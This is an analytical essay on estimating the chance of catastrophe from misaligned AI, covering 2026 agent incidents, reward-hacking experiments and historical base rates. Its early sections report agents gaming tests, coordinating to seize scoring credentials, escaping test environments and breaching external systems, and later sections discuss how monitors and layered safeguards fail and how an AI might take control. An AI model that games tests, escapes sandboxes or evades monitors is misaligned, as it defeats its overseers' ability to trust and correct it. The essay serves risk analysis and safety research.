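The agents' motives were narrower than the scale of the attack suggests. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about how OpenAI would score them or access to the scoring system, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). Gaining credentials to pass a test is power-seeking, but the aim was only a better score. The agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful for improving scores.

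These findings are less certain because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The setting also favoured misbehaviour, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the exercises. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to follow others. Anderson adds that copies of an Anthropic model also coordinated without permission across separate test runs, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

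Anyone whose low conditional estimate depends on the assumption that copies couldn't organise, or that one of them would raise the alarm, should increase that estimate after the July attack. The attack is much weaker evidence that misaligned systems would unite behind a plan to take control from humans, because the agents shared an obstacle and a short-term interest in getting round it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

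Copies of a model with identical weights don't always behave identically. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what makes them behave alike. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code failed it, and told them not to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

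In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In others, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. One agent in each network was set up to cheat and 64 to be honest. The results below all come from one OpenAI model:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
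|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team, only honest work visible | 4% |
| Team, accepted cheat visible | 94% |
| Cheat visible after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| Network, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% (32% without having seen one) |
| New problem, fresh agent with the previous agent's notes | 39% (32% for the comparison group) |
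| New problem in the networks | 0% (none of 3,055) |

These results show how misleading it can be to assume that agents act independently. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least half would cheat in about one of every 225,000 tries. Once all 16 can see an accepted cheat, at least half almost certainly will. The weights are the same in both situations, so testing one agent at a time would miss the danger.

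Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning from a teammate, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label.

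A study of 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures also found that objections alone may not be enough to stop cheating. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a weakness in the automatic checker, and fake proofs spread through a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents resisted, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating. Having AI systems monitor one another therefore helps only if their warnings reach someone who can act on them.

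Using different models may help too. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no company's models reliably avoid copying cheats.

In the conditional estimate, these experiments raise the probability that many copies would misbehave at once, even if each seems safe alone. They are weaker evidence that the copies would share a goal. Most of the agents were imitating a shortcut that helped with the immediate problem, which required no joint plan. A system with a lasting goal of its own would carry it into the next task, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over, and it disappeared completely in the networks when the problem changed.

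### Whether a common goal has to last

Anderson thinks people put too much weight on persistent goals. If something in a shared environment makes many copies misaligned at once, they could do great harm before anyone reacts, even if none of them had harmful goals the day before. A safety argument that relies on AI systems having no persistent goals would not rule out this danger.

He also expects groups of misaligned agents to become more ambitious than their members. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and groups with persistent aims are the most likely to survive attempts to break them up. He describes the July attack as mixed evidence for this. Agents sought one another out after getting stuck and rebuilt their message board after losing it. But while investigators followed them, they stayed focused on the exercises.

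How much a short-lived common goal matters depends partly on the expected pace of AI progress. To disempower humanity, agents acting together would have to make their gains permanent. A group that holds together for four days could do that only if it were far more capable than the people and systems opposing it. Such an advantage is easier to imagine after a sudden jump in capabilities than during a gradual takeoff, so someone who expects a gradual takeoff will want evidence that a common goal survives shutdowns, new tasks and new versions of the model.

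The evidence from 2026 therefore affects the three probabilities differently. The person who put them at 50%, 10% and 10% gave misaligned copies a 0.5% chance of acting together. If the July attack convinces them that copies with a common aim would coordinate successfully half the time, their estimate rises to 2.5%. Raising the remaining 10% would take evidence of a lasting common aim, and if that probability also rose to 50%, the estimate would be 12.5%.

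## How well human institutions are expected to respond

Misaligned systems that act together would still have to overcome the people who want to stop them, so every estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI includes a forecast, often unstated, of how developers, governments and security services would react. In the 2023 study of disagreement, one concerned participant lowered an estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the participant's original model had barely included it.

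A modest difference in confidence that a response will work can mean a large difference in the estimated chance that it fails. Suppose two experts agree that a deployed misaligned AI would try to take control and would succeed unless people stopped it. If one thinks people would stop it 99.5% of the time and the other thinks 75%, their estimates of catastrophe given misaligned AI are 0.5% and 25%, the same as the superforecaster panel's and Carlsmith's.

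### The steps of a response

People have to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to the AI, find someone with the authority to act, shut the system down and recover from the damage. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of working when the earlier ones have worked, the whole response has a 59% chance of working.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect misalignment to be detected early. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before trusting it to run a factory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this screening to fail against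 a very capable system because, they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), such a system would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

Participants in the 2023 study disagreed along similar lines. One concerned participant reasoned that testers would get a warning only if a misaligned system were clever enough to copy itself and avoid shutdown but foolish enough to let them see this. One sceptic thought that systems below superhuman level would be poor liars, because deception uses resources and makes them worse at their jobs.

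Some harms are easier to trace to a cause than others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a faulty product causes a car crash, people can usually trace the crash to it, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds have caused, and regulators have been slow to act on them. An expert who imagines a misaligned AI crashing a power grid will therefore expect a faster response than one who imagines it gradually shifting markets or public opinion.

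Sceptics in the 2023 study generally trusted governments to use their authority. One compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each harm, helped by AIs that look for misaligned ones. The concerned participants replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that governments have handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly. One added that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it has a much larger chance of getting rich, since it would keep the profit while everyone shared the risk.

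Concerned participants and sceptics don't divide as neatly over whether people could shut an AI down. One concerned participant thought an AI would struggle to keep hidden copies running on cloud computers by 2030, because those computers record so much of what happens on them. A sceptic worried that AI tools might become so useful that people couldn't give them up, and raised an estimate slightly, partly for that reason.

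Some sceptics imagine a war, economic disaster or mass death caused by AI, after which humanity recovers and either controls AI or does without it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superhuman AI would leave no survivors.

### Three layers of defence

Developers can compensate for unreliable safeguards by using several. Suppose a company tests a system before release, monitors it in use and limits its access to other computers, and each of these layers fails to stop a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability:

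0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If a single cause defeats all three layers, the chance that they all fail is 10%, and the second and third layers add no protection. The cause could be an AI that recognises when people are watching it, a stolen administrator password or managers rushing to beat a rival.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. In the table below, each layer still fails 10% of the time, but the share of those failures that comes from a common cause varies:

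| Share of failures with a common cause | All three layers fail | All four fail, if the company adds another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a small common cause makes failure 11 times as likely, and adding a fourth layer then hardly helps. The company would do better to look for anything that could defeat all its layers at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing controls on important decisions, such as financial checks and safety regulations, to provide several such layers of protection against misaligned AI. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, which get past every safeguard only by bad luck. But an opponent would search for a way past all of them, so the safeguards' failures would no longer be independent. The 10% figure might also be too low, because a company that measured it on systems that weren't trying to get past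 the safeguards would learn little about one that was.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have time to build these defences. They argue that new AI capabilities change the economy slowly because companies first have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. On readiness for catastrophic risks, he writes, "We have work to do but we're on track."

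Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of institutions working well is the self-driving car industry. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to commercial success, partly because unsafe companies risked losing their licences. But a few companies are a small sample, and car crashes are local and easy to see. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which may matter a great deal in any struggle for control.

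"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage wherever it comes from. To counter fraudulent emails, for example, it favors improving spam filters and browser protections over trying to build an AI that refuses to write such emails. It also supports early warning systems, reporting requirements for AI failures and protection for whistleblowers. It opposes nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI, partly because a society that depends on those limits has little protection left once somebody leaks a model.

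"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges a trade-off in deciding how widely to make powerful AI available. Wide availability strengthens defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. Central control has the opposite effects. Governments have to choose before they know which kind of AI they face, so the chance of a successful response depends partly on whether they guess correctly.

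The journalist Thompson asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow so far, but argues that it creates dangers even its developers can't foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

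In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They have human attackers in mind, but the same seems true of some misaligned systems. Slow adoption limits a misaligned AI that uses only the access its owner gives it, but not one that breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Anyone whose low conditional estimate relies on slow adoption therefore has to explain why a misaligned system would stay within its permissions.

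Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that decades of accumulated procedures and veto points have weakened the US government, and they call its efforts on resilience so far "underwhelming". Their approach requires more of government than restricting a few companies would, because many agencies have to pass on warnings, spend money and work together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. If institutions can't do that, their argument supports a higher estimate of catastrophe than Narayanan's phrase "on track" suggests.

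*AI is not normal technology* objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, so a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It still suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to hold back defenders.

### A far more capable opponent

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that better institutions would help much once a system is far more capable than people. They compare facing such a system to playing chess against a top computer program. You can't predict its moves, or you would play as well as it does, but you can predict that you will lose. So they aren't reassured by the fact that nobody can describe exactly how an AI would defeat an army.

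Yudkowsky and Soares think the usual way institutions learn from failure won't work for AI alignment. Engineers improved aircraft by studying crashes, but they say the decisive test of alignment comes when an AI is first able to kill everyone, and no one would survive a failed test to learn from it. Earlier systems can provide practice, but a method that works on a system too weak to escape might not work on one strong enough to do so.

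Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI deception as an engineering problem, arguing that defenders can detect it by inspecting a system's internal workings and using other AI systems. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, so an AI's intelligence would not automatically give it power. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these advantages shrink as the gap in ability between AI and humans grows. Carlsmith's objection to relying on rival AIs also applies to using AI systems to detect deception.

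Much of this dispute is about how capable the misaligned system would be. Suppose the human response would prevent catastrophe 95% of the time against a system only slightly better than human experts, and 5% of the time against the stronger system Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The probability of catastrophe given misaligned AI would then be 14% if the stronger system has a 10% chance of being the one deployed, and 50% if it has a 50% chance. Two people can therefore agree about how well institutions would respond to each system and still give very different estimates.

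Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about what institutions could do before such a system exists, and they call for an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. But a treaty that prevents deployment lowers the total risk of catastrophe without changing the estimated risk given misaligned AI.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which no AI attacks anybody. They argue that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and ordinary competition can push them further in the same direction. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens' goodwill less, much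 like one funded by oil.

A gradual loss of human control to AI would undermine every step of a response. There might never be a single event to detect or attribute, the officials with the authority to act might rely on AI for advice, and shutting the systems down might stop food deliveries and hospitals. Extra time might not help, because institutions would be losing their ability to correct the problem while they waited. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, but they see it as time to prepare, so people who expect the same pace can reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

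Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could concentrate power and weaken democracy, and they consider these problems more important than a sudden takeover. But they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) finds that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one both assume uninterrupted technological progress. But a recession or a political backlash could interrupt progress while people still have influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think that regulation and international coordination could help.

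Their scenario can happen even when AI systems do what their owners want, so it adds to the total risk. It also raises the estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI, especially for disempowerment, if a misaligned system appears after institutions have weakened.

### Deployment and policy in the 2023 study

The 2023 study has some direct evidence of how much the two groups expect of institutions. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely. The sceptics' median was 20.4% and the concerned group's was 4%. The difference doesn't measure trust in institutions alone, because the question covered AI that was too expensive to use as well as decisions by governments and companies to hold back.

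Some of this confidence should disappear when the question assumes misaligned deployment, because restraint has then already failed. The failure also reveals something about the institutions involved. Suppose there is an 80% chance that institutions are careful and a 20% chance that they are careless:

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before anything happens | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of deploying a misaligned AI | 5% | 50% |
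| Chance if a misaligned deployment happens | 29% | 71% |
| Chance that the response then fails | 1% | 30% |

In an example with invented numbers, someone who forgets to update would put the chance of a failed response at 6.8%. Learning that a misaligned AI is in use makes it much more likely that institutions are careless, which raises the correct figure to about 22%. The same effect will appear whenever carelessness makes institutions more likely both to deploy a misaligned AI and to respond badly to it. Sceptics therefore have a reason to give a higher conditional estimate than their general view of institutions would suggest.

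Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about specific policies that might exist by 2030, and how each would affect participants' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. The table gives the group medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptical | Catastrophe if yes / if no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / if no: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
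| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 listed AI policies | 36% | 50% | 18% / 28% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

A pause would more than halve the concerned group's estimate but barely change the sceptics'. One explanation is that the sceptics already assumed people would react well, though they also had other reasons for their low estimates, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. Required testing would not change either group's median. Although an attempted shutdown is also a response, it would make both groups more worried because it would show that an AI had sought power.

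These answers are not very stable. In a ten-minute version of the policy question, which required only four of the 12 policies, the concerned group's median was 65% and the sceptics' was 15%. The version in the table gave people about an hour and required five policies, which is a harder condition to meet, but the sceptics' median was more than three times as high.

Concerned participants often predicted that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet the three who lowered their estimates because of policy reactions lowered them by 30, 5 and 3 percentage points. People may find it easier to judge an actual response than a hypothetical one.

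### Responses in 2026

In 2026, companies and governments had to respond to real misbehaviour by AI agents, though we know of no attempt to take control from humans in any of the cases below.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. On August 18, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

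An optimist can say that a leading company gave up 11 days of its most valuable work and then improved its safeguards. A pessimist can say that about a month after the first pause, a model got access it shouldn't have had, and that a serious alignment problem might take much longer than 11 days to solve. The 35 seconds are also counted from when somebody gives the order, so that speed helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

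The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how long the earlier steps can take. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal, which holds public health insurance data, in June, but the government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It could be the kind of warning shot that sceptics rely on, since it did little damage and the government now plans tougher rules. But at METR's latest pace, three months is most of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, and a system trying to spread could have used that time. The delay is worrying whether OpenAI took months to detect the breach or to report it, though the two problems need different solutions.

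In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditors as one way to stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, and the accord set deadlines only months ahead. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. In the 2023 study, even a legal requirement to test systems did not change either group's median estimate, so there is little reason to expect a voluntary audit to change estimates before its results are known.

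The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Optimists can point to a regulator with real penalties pursuing two of the world's leading AI companies, while pessimists can point out that the investigations had still not begun five months after the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers also argue that the law exempts research. If so, the Commission could keep a finished model off the market but could do nothing about the tests from which the agents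 escaped.

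## The lack of comparable past cases

The events of 2026 are hard to interpret partly because nobody has a long record of misaligned AI systems to compare them with. Forecasters normally start from a record of similar cases. If 30 of a country's last 100 bridges opened late, a forecaster would first give the next one a 30% chance of opening late, then adjust for details such as an unusually experienced builder. The 30% is the base rate, and the 100 bridges it comes from are the reference class.

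The forecaster has to choose the class, and could equally have counted only railway bridges, or all public buildings. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice matters little for car insurance, where using a different set of past accidents might change an estimate by 20%. It matters more in politics, as in an example they take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 2023 study of disagreement. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

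Experts have not agreed on a reference class, or set of comparable past cases, for catastrophe given misaligned AI. Plausible candidates give starting estimates from 0.03% to 81%, before experts consider any facts about AI.

### Three thousand centuries of survival

One candidate is humanity's own record. Humans have never gone extinct, but a base rate of exactly zero would be absurd, since it would rule out extinction forever. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this problem. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at:

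(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the success rate. Laplace derived it by assuming that, before any evidence, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Under this rule, a new machine that has run for ten days without a fault has a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of breaking down on the eleventh.

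Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite fossils of modern humans that are about 200,000 and 315,000 years old. If the species is 300,000 years old, it has survived 3,000 centuries, and Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1/3,002, or about 0.03%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without Laplace's assumption. If the risk were one in 87,000 every year, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. Over a century, this limit comes to about 0.1%. They also tested whether survivorship bias undermines the argument, since only a species that has survived can study its own record, and found that the bias is small in most of their models. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived long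 enough to produce scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would have found a short record. Animal extinctions give a similar figure. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a normal rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02%.

So 0.03% is a reasonable estimate of the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that the record can't be used to rule out high risks from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. If only the 81 years since 1945 are counted, when people have had nuclear weapons, Laplace's rule gives a 55% chance of extinction in the next 100 years. That forecast isn't credible either, because 81 years is too short a record to outweigh the rule's starting assumption.

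The problem is worse for an estimate that assumes misaligned AI, since there was no misaligned AI in any of the 3,000 centuries. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 50%, which reflects complete ignorance. Someone might count the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach as two misaligned deployments that ended without a catastrophe, which gives 25%. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a separate trial gives 0.14%. Neither count is much evidence about a system capable of taking control, because these agents couldn't do that.

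### What happened to large animals

The concerned group in the 2023 study preferred to ask what happens to other species when a more intelligent one arrives. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more lived in the late Quaternary, roughly the last 50,000 years, and that only 11 survived to the year 1000. The 46 that died out (81%) included giant ground sloths and many relatives of the elephant. Researchers have argued about the cause for over 200 years. Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were mainly responsible and find little support for a major influence from climate.

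Extinctions caused by human hunters fit the conditional question better than the survival record does, because these cases start after the more capable species has arrived. They also show that the stronger side can wipe out the weaker one without wanting it dead, since the hunters were after food and the extinctions were a by-product.

But the extinction rate depends on which animals are counted. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* puts losses among mammals of all sizes at 351 species since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 129,000 years ago, which is equal to only 5% or 6% of the roughly 6,000 species alive today. The rate also varies by place. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* reports that no part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while losses in Australia and the Americas were exceptionally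 high. Africa's animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for a very long time, whereas no human relatives had reached Australia or the Americas before modern humans did. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could argue that Africa is the better comparison, because people would have time to adapt to AI as it improved.

Extinction counts also understate the harm to large animals. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used genetic data to reconstruct past populations of 139 surviving large species and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. An expert estimating disempowerment rather than extinction could therefore take a figure above 90% from the same history.

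The comparison is weak partly because humans design AI systems, can test them before release, can write laws about them and can ask some of them for help against others, whereas mammoths had no such advantages over humans. The extinctions also took thousands of years, so the 81% is not a rate per century. People who expect humans to keep their advantages over AI will give the comparison little weight, while people who expect a large gap in ability will think these advantages make little difference.

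### Conquerors and coups

The available historical cases are conflicts between people. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. These cases suggest that a small force with better equipment can defeat a state of millions, which a misaligned AI would have to do.

Cortés and Pizarro both succeeded, and under Laplace's rule two successes in two attempts give a 75% chance that the next attempt succeeds. But failed expeditions are less famous. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico alive. Adding his expedition lowers the figure to 60%, and a thorough search for failures would probably lower it further. There is no agreed list of such attempts, so the rate mostly depends on which ones a forecaster has heard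 of. Cortés and Pizarro also had help beyond their equipment. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, smallpox killed many of his opponents, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. A misaligned AI might find human allies too, but a forecast would have to assume that separately.

Coups are better documented. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227, or about 50%, succeeded. Coups resemble an AI takeover in that a few insiders with access to important systems seize control before others can organise. But the 50% is the success rate of actual attempts, and plotters tend to try when they expect to win. A misaligned AI might never try, or might be caught while planning. The paper also counts a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for a week, whereas disempowerment is permanent and covers nearly everyone.

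The estimated rate depends heavily on which outcome counts as success. None of the 457 coup attempts gave anyone control of the world, so Laplace's rule puts the rate at 0.2%. This comparison is biased toward a low estimate, because no coup leader was trying to take over the world.

### Earlier warnings about technology

Sceptics can point to many past predictions that new technology would cause disaster. One sceptic in the 2023 study mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. No prediction that a new technology would cause human extinction has come true. If there have been ten serious ones, Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance that the next will come true, and if there have been 100, it gives 1%. The estimate therefore depends on which warnings count as seriously meant.

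Past predictions of human extinction are one possible comparison, because the case for concern about AI is also a prediction made largely by argument. None of them has come true, but that was guaranteed, since nobody would survive to look back on a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters have a mixed record. In 1974, chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Other warnings lead people to prevent the disaster. Programmers spent years correcting code before 2000, which may be part of why Y2K caused so little disruption. An estimate that starts with misaligned AI already in use assumes that one such effort at prevention has failed.

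The table puts the starting estimates in order:

| Past cases | Record | Starting estimate | Chance of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | No extinction in 3,000 centuries | 0.03% | Extinction within a century |
| Coups, judged as world takeovers | 0 of 457 | 0.2% | One group gaining control of the world |
| Warnings of extinction from technology | 0 of 100 (assumed) | 1% | The next warning coming true |
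| All mammals | 351 species lost | 5–6% | Extinction over about 129,000 years |
| Large mammals in sub-Saharan Africa | Up to 13% lost | up to 13% | Extinction alongside humans |
| Coups | 227 of 457 | 50% | An attempt succeeding for a week |
| Small conquering forces | 2 of 3 | 60% | An expedition defeating a state |
| Plant-eating mammals over a tonne | 46 of 57 lost | 81% | Extinction after humans spread |

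The highest estimate is about 2,400 times the lowest. The named reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed by a factor of more than 600, so disagreement about which past cases to start from could by itself produce a spread as large as the reviewers'.

### How the 2023 participants used the past

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many disagreements between their two groups went beyond AI. The sceptics, who assumed that the world usually changes slowly, pointed out that old technologies tend to last longer than predicted, and that new ones take longer to spread than their supporters expect. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments, partly because many steps must hold, and one said that "reality usually overwhelms theory".

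Some members of the concerned group thought base rates were of little use for AI. One considered it less appropriate than usual to stay close to reference classes and preferred to argue about AI systems directly. Another wrote that base rates wouldn't help much if AI could make the economy grow by 15% a year. But members of this group did change their estimates when their view of the historical evidence changed. One had relied on the fate of other human species, such as the Neanderthals, after modern humans appeared. This participant checked the evidence, found it less bleak than expected, and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%.

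Sceptics and concerned participants both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will keep living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Each side therefore thought the other had the burden of proof and could consider its own estimate the cautious one.

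The groups also trusted different people. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much participants expected to learn from the answers to various questions. The sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing from whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but that was the concerned group's second most informative question. Participants were probably treating a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, and they didn't expect to be persuaded by evidence that persuaded the other side's experts.

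Each group knew the weakness of its own approach. The concerned participants knew that many people had predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the sceptics knew that no reference class is perfect and that major changes sometimes happen quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people favour one approach over the other, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may contribute. With only 22 participants, the study is too small to separate these factors.

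### Thousands of cases that still don't help

Estimating the chance of extinction is difficult even when there are many past cases. titotal uses terrorism as an example of a threat with excellent data. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the number of attacks that deadly by the same factor. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next 50 years.

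titotal tells readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer would be 1,000 or more times lower. The slope also changed during the 50 years, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven further orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion.

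Extrapolation works better for asteroids than for terrorism, where attackers change their methods and governments respond. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. But titotal notes that even for asteroids, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that people would deflect one in time.

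A similar analysis of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and titotal expects that any trend would imply a tiny risk. But the trend would be based on today's systems, and the concern is about much more capable ones.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to somebody who doubts it by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think nothing comparable has happened before, and that comparisons with animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They know of no theory of AI that would let forecasters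 calculate the probability, as physics does for asteroid impacts. They call estimates based on personal judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record on other questions doesn't solve this, they argue, because it can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that. The second forecaster overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. The first method also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean high.

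Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a number nobody can explain isn't one. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise, but for policy they recommend measures that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

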